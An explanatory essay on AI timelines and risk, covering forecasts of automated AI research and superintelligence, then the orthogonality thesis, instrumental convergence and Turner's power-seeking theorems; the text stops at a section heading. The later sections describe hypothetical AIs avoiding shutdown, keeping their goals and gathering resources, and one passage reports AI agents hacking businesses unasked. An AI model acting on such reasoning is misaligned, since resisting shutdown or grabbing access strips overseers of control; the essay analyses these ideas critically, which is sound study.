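The development of Covid-19 vaccines shows what can shorten trials. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within about two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Manufacturing and testing took up almost all of those eleven months. That was still extremely fast, because governments paid for factories in advance, companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and the virus was so common that differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people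 soon appeared. Better reasoning could help plan this work, but it couldn't replace the money, permission or volunteers.

AI could increase the number of new drugs more than it shortens the time each one takes to develop. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Companies could also run more trials at once. In the example, new medicines might start to appear in large numbers seven or eight years after the AI arrived, with very few before then.

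Simulation can replace an experiment when scientists understand the system well enough. Engineers test chip designs in software before making them, but nobody can yet simulate a patient. The mathematician Kim Jae-kyoung expects biological data never to match the scale of the internet, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Scientists weigh what AI really knows at Daesung science forum*. He cited a study of cells with two altered genes, in which adding up the known effects of each alteration predicted the result better than five celebrated AI models did. Cheaper experiments help to provide more of this data. Another speaker at the forum said that the cost of one experiment in his laboratory had fallen from about $200 a sample to $20. Lower costs allow scientists to test more samples, but they don't make the cells grow faster.

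Construction sets a similar limit on AI itself, which needs hardware and energy, as Vinding notes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*

Narayanan also thinks that some tasks have hard limits and that people are often already close to them. He is surely right about the weather, which nobody will predict precisely a year ahead because tiny errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless. His wider claim, that a surprising number of tasks are like this, has to be checked task by task, and the autumn's mathematics shows that people were not near the limit in that field.

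Narayanan concludes from such cases that the obstacles to superintelligence lie outside the laboratory. That follows only if superintelligence means achievements such as curing cancer. Bostrom's definition requires an AI to be much better than the best human brains. An AI could meet that standard before it had cured anyone, because human experts also have to wait for trial results. Slow experiments would delay superintelligence only if the AI first needed new physical data to outperform those experts.

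### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society by the same slow route as earlier general-purpose technologies, including ones as major as electricity and the internet.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish methods, applications and diffusion. A method is an advance in what AI can do, such as a better language model. An application is a product built on it, such as a coding agent. Diffusion is the spread of products into use, which Narayanan now divides into early adoption and adaptation, when organisations change how they work. Models can improve every few months, but he expects adaptation to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software.

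Electricity is his main example. Factory owners first replaced their central steam engine with an electric generator but changed nothing else, which brought little benefit. The large gains came after about 40 years, when they had rearranged factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Unlike electricity, AI could help to plan the reorganisation and write the software for it. People could also found new companies around AI instead of rebuilding old ones. Customers would still need to trust the result, and lawmakers would still need to change the rules.

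Software is a good test because programmers took up AI early and face few legal barriers. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

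Amdahl's law implies that eightfold faster coding would raise total output by 30% if coding had been about a quarter of the work. Earlier surveys put the share between 9% and 61%, so a 30% rise is plausible without any further explanation. The calculation is rough because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and a release today may contain more than one did before. In another dataset that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, only 44% of the code that agents produced remained in the versions developers saved.

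In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. New York State asks companies that report mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies fill in the form themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI tends to reduce hiring rather than cause dismissals. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI.

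Many people can adopt AI without using it much. Older figures in Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* show about 40% of American adults using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Forecasts that AI will quickly replace workers have a poor record. Ten years ago Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their numbers have since grown.

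Narayanan and Kapoor think people will still need to make decisions and take responsibility as models improve. This is partly a prediction and partly a proposal, since they want norms, laws and policy to keep people accountable even if the technical barriers disappear. A government or company under competitive pressure might choose otherwise. In *ai is not normal technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong accepts their points about unreliable systems and slow adoption in safety-critical work but thinks they greatly understate how far AI could change human life.

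They also doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and superintelligence far above. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan distinguished between recursive self-improvement, human-like AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none of them implies any other. Epoch's index is evidence against the strongest form of the doubt about a single scale, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. But its benchmarks lean towards coding and mathematics, and a high score on them is weak evidence of common sense. These doubts are a good reason not to predict superintelligence from a single rising measure. They don't rule it out, because a system that beat the best people at nearly every task would qualify however the tasks were weighted.

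### Whether AI research can come first

People who expect a fast feedback loop reply that AI could transform its own development long before hospitals or law firms have adapted. An AI company doesn't have to win over customers or wait for new laws before it uses a model internally. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast in February that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, mostly through AI. Agent use at OpenAI has grown since then, as the forecast would suggest, though agent hours are a poor measure of research done.

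This is a good answer to the argument from adoption. If a few companies can build superintelligence, most firms' limited use of AI doesn't affect when it arrives. Some effects might also come before widespread adoption. Mother Jones reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR expects systems that emerge from such a loop to be able to develop new weapons very quickly. Narayanan accepts the basic point, since he says his framework holds unless a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, intervenes.

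The reply only partly answers the argument about slow experiments. AI research mostly needs computer experiments, which take hours or months rather than a decade, so slow drug trials wouldn't delay it. But more chips and power stations would still take years to build. Cotra's weapons might also take years if they needed new factories or long physical tests.

Automating AI research wouldn't necessarily give AI the abilities it lacks. Automated researchers might discover how to make AI learn on the job, but only if that research doesn't require abilities they lack. Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to make AI faster and more efficient, because a computer can measure both, but he expects much less improvement in creativity. If good AI research depends on judging which ideas are worth a costly training run, people will remain the bottleneck until models can make that judgment too.

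## How forecasters arrive at dates, and why the dates differ

Nobody knows exactly how capable AI would have to be to run its own research, so no trend line shows when it will be able to. A forecaster has to choose a level of capability, extend a trend until it reaches that level, and decide how much to trust the resulting date. The AI Futures Project publishes its numbers for all three steps, which makes its forecast the easiest to examine.

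### From a trend to a date

The first milestone in the group's model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones are the superhuman AI researcher, top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The group then has to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe three trends that can help:

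- METR's time horizon.
- Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.
- AI companies' revenue, a rough guide to how much useful work customers get from the models.

The original model used only the time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now prefers coding uplift, where the target is less uncertain.

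A simplified version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time has these effects:

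| Change to Kokotajlo's numbers | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.04, the low end of METR's follow-up trial | April 2030 |
| Uplift is now 4, the average in Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | September 2027 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, the full model's central value | September 2028 |

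Uncertainty about how much AI helps today moves the date by two and a half years. METR thinks its own figure is too low, and the staff survey's is probably too high.

The growth rate also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed, which is uplift minus 1, therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Exaggeration by staff distorts the doubling time if it grows over time, but not if they always overstate the extra speed by the same factor, because that leaves the ratio between the start and end of the series unchanged.

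Each author then weighs the three methods and adds judgement about whatever the model leaves out. These were their forecasts for an Automated Coder in August, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
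| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the date the simple method gives with his own numbers. The three forecasters use the same model and most of the same evidence, but their 90% dates are up to forty years apart, mainly because they disagree about how long things could take if present trends do not continue.

### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

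*AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in April 2025, has AI taking over all coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing, but later in 2025 he told Rodriguez it had moved to 2029. By January 2026 he expected an Automated Coder in late 2029, and Lifland expected one in early 2032.

In April both moved their dates earlier, Kokotajlo to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this partly to METR's enlarged task set and results for newer models, which led them to shorten the time horizon's assumed doubling time from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per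 doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by six months.

The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They tried several ways of working out what this implied for a superhuman AI researcher:

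| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
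| Tom Davidson's toy model, if better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

For the last method, the group used the full model to simulate many futures, each with different assumptions, and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Half of these reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. The date gets later if the futures must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

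A filter like this is reliable only if the number it uses is accurate. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's pace has risen only 1.3-fold, and if AI caused 80% of that rise, AI alone would have raised the pace 1.24-fold. There would then be much less reason to change the forecast. Most of the other methods also start from figures about Anthropic, so their agreement is little evidence that those figures are right.

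The group published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not establish why its model had been wrong. All its authors still moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. On 27 November, Kokotajlo told Patel that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, but that this might come in 2028 or 2029.

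### What changed Christiano's mind

Christiano does not use such a model. In 2023, when Patel first interviewed him, he gave very advanced AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Spread evenly, the 15% works out to between 2% and 3% a year. In November 2026 he told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a single year if development does not slow. The two milestones may not be identical, but no plausible difference in wording explains a gap that large.

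His estimates of the danger have changed less clearly:

| When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover, with no deadline | 22% |
| 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| 9 September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

The September figures are from Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more precise than Christiano's literal words in November. Measured in ratios, the halfway point between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so his September figure of 4% would also be "more like" 10% than 1%.

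There is better evidence that what he said about the feedback loop changed. In September he put the chance that automated research would lead to sustained acceleration at 50%, and by November at about two thirds, though Infobae reports that he called the data weak. His two main reasons were AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and the evidence from METR and Anthropic that progress had roughly doubled in pace. According to BetaKit, heSaid in Toronto that October's mathematics results were "an extremely alarming warning shot" and asked what would follow if the same thing happened in machine learning. He also cited a Center for AI Safety test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems did under 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now do around 40%.

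thezvi quotes him as admitting that his most obvious past mistake was to expect slower progress. His view of the danger at a given level of effort has barely moved. In 2023 he put the chance of takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. In his November lectures, Christiano gave the same figure for the fastest and easiest route. A one-third chance of superintelligence within a year, multiplied by one half, is about 17%, which fits his remark that going full speed would mean significantly more than a 10% risk in the coming year.

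These are rough opinions, as he says. In the lectures he said there was no quantitative model and no set of comparable past events. In 2023 he warned that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new.

### What the dates refer to

Other forecasts come from company leaders, surveys and prediction platforms. Hinton told a conference in August 2025 that five to twenty years was a reasonable bet for AGI. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Amodei gave a "country of geniuses in a data center" a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and thought it could come much sooner. OpenAI has a target date for an automated AI researcher.

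Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and superforecasters. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Condition | Made | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Several extrapolations, a simulation and judgement |
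| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year: about one third | No slowdown | November 2026 | Judgement |
| Erdil | Full automation: median 2040 | None given | November 2026 | Judgement |
| Hinton | AGI in 5 to 20 years | None given | August 2025 | Judgement |
| Amodei | "Country of geniuses" within ten years: 90% | None given | February 2026 | Judgement based on past scaling |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | It is a target | September 2026 | Company plan |
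| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI in August 2028, general AI in October 2032 | None | July 2026 | Combined public forecasts |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI: median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | AGI arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Panel survey |
| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task: 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science | Autumn 2023 | Survey of researchers |

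The wording of a question can move the answer by decades. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is just a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Forecasts can also differ for the more reasonable cause that they use different milestones. Metaculus requires a general AI to be able to assemble a model car, so its forecast is partly about robots. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system could automate AI research long before it could do that.

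Dates also differ because some forecasts are conditional. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 55% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 55%, or about 39%. The forecaster can say both that, without a slowdown, it will probably arrive in 2027, and that it probably won't arrive in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's condition has a similar effect. Its panel gave an 80% chance that most members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so the unconditional median is later than 2050.

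A forecaster can seem bold or cautious depending on which of their numbers people quote. Amodei gave a 90% chance of powerful AI within ten years, while Lifland's 90% date in August was 2070, for a much less demanding milestone. Amodei was therefore more confident than Lifland about how late powerful AI could arrive, even though his forecast sounds mild next to the AI Futures dates.

Some forecasters who seem to disagree are predicting different things. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan defends his forecast that AI's effects will take decades. That forecast isn't about AI's abilities, so he could keep it even if an Automated Coder appeared in 2028.

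### How much depends on the feedback loop

Definitions explain much less of the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil said they differ mainly on how likely they think a software-only singularity is, meaning a feedback loop that could fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months without any increase in chips. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil still expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

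Kokotajlo's forecast requires AI to automate its own research soon and progress to accelerate greatly as a result. For illustration, if he gave the first a 75% chance by the end of 2028 and the second a 70% chance once the first happens, the chance of both would be about 52%. Someone who agreed about automation but gave the acceleration only a 20% chance would arrive at 15%, close to Erdil's answer, so disagreement about the acceleration alone can produce the whole difference.

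A small disagreement about the loop can also move a median by many years. Suppose two people agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 if the loop takes off, and otherwise around 2040, give or take several years. If one gives the loop a 55% chance and the other gives it 45%, the first has a median of 2028 and the second has a median in the 2030s. Medians can therefore change sharply when belief in the loop is near one half, which is one reason a single report could change so many dates in November.

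Christiano's September statement also depends heavily on the same step. He thought that fully automating AI research could take from several months to several years. If the resulting feedback loop was strong enough, he thought six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the years since 2017, when researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

Forecasters can doubt current systems and still predict an early date if they expect AI to help improve AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive at work because they learn poorly. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI will help remove such weaknesses.

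### Track records

The best-known failed forecast came in 1965 from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. He predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was badly wrong, and his mistake is a reason to be wary when experts generalise from early successes in their own field. Simon had nothing like today's measured trends, but forecasters still can't tell from those trends what level of ability is enough.

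More recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. But forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and the actual top score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

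*AI 2027* can be checked in more detail because it contained many dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario's. They raised this to around 75% in July, and in August put it at 70% to 90%.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-year | It reached 74.5% |
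| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| The 80% time horizon follows the group's April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The last result depends on which curve one uses. The group's originally published graph contained an error, and against it, progress was 0.66 times as fast as predicted. The total also depends on how one averages the predictions. Grouping them by category gives 58% to 66%, while counting each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

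At 65% of the scenario's speed, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The two authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. The scenario's predictions for 2025 were somewhat early, which is a respectable result for forecasts of this kind but limited evidence, since the authors graded themselves and the boldest claims concern 2027. In February they judged AI's contribution to research to be behind the scenario, but nine months later they put it five months ahead, mainly because of METR's report.

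Company leaders' forecasts need the same scrutiny. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He says the prediction came true at Anthropic but not everywhere, and Mowshowitz counts it as a clear miss.

### Interests and shared sources

Forecasts of imminent superintelligence can help an AI company attract investors and staff. Urgency also helps some safety organisations raise money. Infobae reports that Gizmodo made this point but thought it would be cynical to stop there. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company depends on the idea that language models aren't enough, and a scholar known for calling AI a normal technology would find it awkward to change position.

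Motives like these are a reason to check the evidence, but they cannot show that a forecast is wrong. Some forecasts also conflict with the forecaster's apparent interest. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better.

A company's spending is not necessarily a better guide to what its leaders expect than their speeches. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic invests less than Amodei's optimism would suggest, but a company can have good reason for that. If it buys computing power in expectation of revenue that arrives a year late, it may go bankrupt even if it was right about the technology.

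Selection bias is harder to correct for than financial interest. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join an AI company or a safety group. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that many people at the leading companies, though not all, expect something like *AI 2027*, but their numbers partly reflect who applied for the jobs. The AI Futures authors give such opinions only a little weight. They sensibly give them some because if nobody inside the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a strong reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. Academic surveys have their own selection problem, since most of the researchers they reach have never seen an unreleased model.

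Forecasters also draw on each other's work. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) shortened his timelines partly because of Christiano's interview. Christiano and the AI Futures Project had both cited METR's report, whose conclusion relies on one company's data, most of which outsiders cannot see. Three alarming forecasts in ten days are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. If METR has overestimated AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration, all three are too early for the same reason. The case for slow change has a similar weakness, because much of it relies on a few historical examples, especially the electrification of factories.

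## Whether greater intelligence brings conflicting goals

Superintelligence arriving soon would be much less alarming if it had no reason to act against people. The usual argument that it would have a reason combines three claims: that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, that systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, including power, and that developers can't reliably give a system the goal they intend. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this "Problem of Power-Seeking" as one of two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

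### Intelligence can serve almost any goal

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (a goal an agent pursues for its own sake). Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. For example, an extremely intelligent AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

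Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A chess program shows how that skill can be separate from the goal. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score it maximises, the same search that found winning moves will find losing ones equally well. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal, or an agent that wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

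According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could be devoted to human welfare or indifferent to it. The thesis doesn't give a probability for either. It implies only that we can't infer that a system will be benevolent from the fact that it is intelligent.

### Whether greater intelligence brings better values

Some people hope that this inference is sound after all. Moral realists, who think some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone believes, can defend it in four steps:

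1. There are moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would discover them, as it would discover facts of mathematics.
3. Anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong has some motivation not to do it.
4. In a superintelligence, that motivation would be strong enough to decide what it does.

The idea has some appeal, because people sometimes change how they live after hearing a moral argument. The philosopher Derek Parfit also argued that some preferences are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. If that preference is irrational, perhaps cruelty is too, and a perfectly rational mind would give up both.

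Bostrom replies that Parfit's man could still be superb at predicting and planning. The man would then be intelligent in the sense that matters for what he can do to the world, even if philosophers rightly called him irrational. The third step is also open to doubt. David Hume thought beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. A con artist, for example, may understand fairness very well and use that knowledge to choose victims.

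The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if full moral understanding always brings some motivation to act morally, a superintelligence might lack the faculty needed for that understanding, or have other desires that override the motivation. People often do things they believe to be wrong, so the fourth step needs a separate argument.

Moral insight might also lead an AI to oppose humans, for example if it correctly concluded that people had treated animals or AI systems unjustly. The moral realist therefore has to show both that a superintelligence would act on the moral facts and that those facts are compatible with human interests.

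The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could escape human control relies on general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on their goals. The claim that AI could go on making paperclips forever relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given end. A system that could escape our control could also ask whether paperclips are worth making, and a system without that ability might be too narrow to escape.

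However, a single definition of intelligence can serve both purposes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A highly intelligent system in this sense would need to understand ethics, if only to predict what people will do. It could also judge whether its goal was worthwhile, using the standards it already had.

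Müller and Cannon give a good reason not to assume that a superintelligence would keep one simple goal, since people with broad minds revise their goals. But they don't show that the revisions would favour us. Orthogonality still holds as a claim about what is possible, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good values.

### Different goals, similar means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers counteract them. Bostrom's list of these means includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, self-improvement and getting resources.

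The sand-counting AI, for example, places no value on its own existence, but it will count less sand if someone switches it off. If someone changes its goal to making paperclips, it will stop counting altogether, which is a disaster by the standard of its current goal. More computers and robots would let it count faster.

These tendencies have exceptions. An AI that can copy itself need not protect every copy, as long as another copy pursues the same goal. An AI might also change a goal to win trust, for example by making honesty a final goal and letting others verify the change before they deal with the AI.

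Steven Pinker, a psychologist, and Yann LeCun think that people who fear power-hungry AI mistake a feature of evolved animals for a feature of intelligence. Our ancestors competed for food, mates and rank, and natural selection favoured those who wanted to survive and to dominate others. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that an AI which did not evolve under this competition would lack these instincts. Pinker similarly holds that a system can be intelligent without wanting anything.

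Bostrom agrees that the word "drive" is misleading. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. In a debate with Russell and others, LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without adding terms to keep it safe.

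That answer changes the subject from what intelligence produces to what designers can reliably build in. Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't create a lust for power, but this doesn't refute the claim that power is useful for many goals, which doesn't assume such a lust. Their argument from evolution is also weaker for language models than for machines in general, because these models learn to imitate the writing of people who fear death and want status, and could pick up those evolved motives from it.

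### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to replace such intuitions with mathematics. It models an environment as a set of states, such as positions in a game, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

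Here is a small example. An agent chooses between two branches:

- **Off**, where it stays for ever.
- **On**, where it can then choose A, B or C and stay there for ever.

Suppose the four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the agent shuts itself down in those 6 and stays on in the other 18. The example gives no value to survival itself. The agent usually avoids Off because three of the four end states are on the other branch. If there were 99 end states on that branch, Off would be best in only 1% of cases.

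The theorem generalises this to any reward function and every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers, the larger branch is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the smaller one. The proof pairs each version where Off is best with a different version where On is best, by swapping the rewards of Off and A, which makes A best.

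Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and the formula averages over possible reward functions. It subtracts R(s), the reward of s itself, because the agent can no longer affect that reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2 and On has a power of 3/4, which is the average value of the largest of three such numbers.

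The result depends on the agent being patient. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to keep its options open, since Off and On are equally likely to have the higher immediate reward. A patient agent in the video game Pac-Man would usually avoid the ghosts, even under reward functions unrelated to the game's score, because being caught leads only to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of others.

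The model assumes a finite number of states and an agent that can observe its state completely and acts optimally. Few real tasks meet these conditions. Even in the model, seeking power isn't always best. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. They said they hadn't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, and they didn't know when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it from others.

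In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed some of the earlier assumptions. They found that the tendency doesn't require an agent to choose optimally, only that changing the agent's goal can redirect its decisions from one outcome to another. In the example above, an agent that picked at random between the two best end states would still end in Off only a quarter of the time.

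### Why the theorem doesn't predict what trained systems want

We can learn about a trained system by counting reward functions only if training is about equally likely to produce any of them. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers of up to four digits using just 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Functions that get those 992 sums right but most others wrong vastly outnumber functions that add correctly. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, but such networks do learn to add, because training is more likely to produce some functions than others.

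Turner now makes this criticism himself. He regards his earlier focus on optimal policies as a mistake, and says the first paper wrongly treated reward as a trained system's goal. Reward only shapes the network during training, so a system can receive a lot of it without having reward as its goal, just as a child who gets sweets for practising the piano may come to love music, or sweets, or neither. He thinks the second paper is more likely to apply to real systems.

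Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also objects to how the model divides the world into states. Suppose designers replace the single Off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland has 100 end states and the other branch still has three, Dreamland is best in 97% of cases. By the theorem's logic, most agents would choose to go there. If a sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, then the number of states never mattered, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

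A defender of the theorem could answer that real goals are mostly about the outside world, where an agent that has been switched off can do nothing. This is plausible, but it assumes something about what AI systems want, and the theorem was meant to hold without such an assumption. Thorstad makes a similar point about people. Someone who could help an old woman across the road could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but listing more crimes doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

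The theorem explains why shutdown would get in the way of most goals a patient agent could have, but it doesn't give the probability that a trained system will have one of those goals. Turner is nonetheless very worried. In October 2026 he put the chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years at one in three, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports that he called the figure an intuitive assessment. In NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he says he is worried because AI agents have hacked into real businesses without being asked to, so his worry doesn't add support to the theorem.

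### How strong the convergence is

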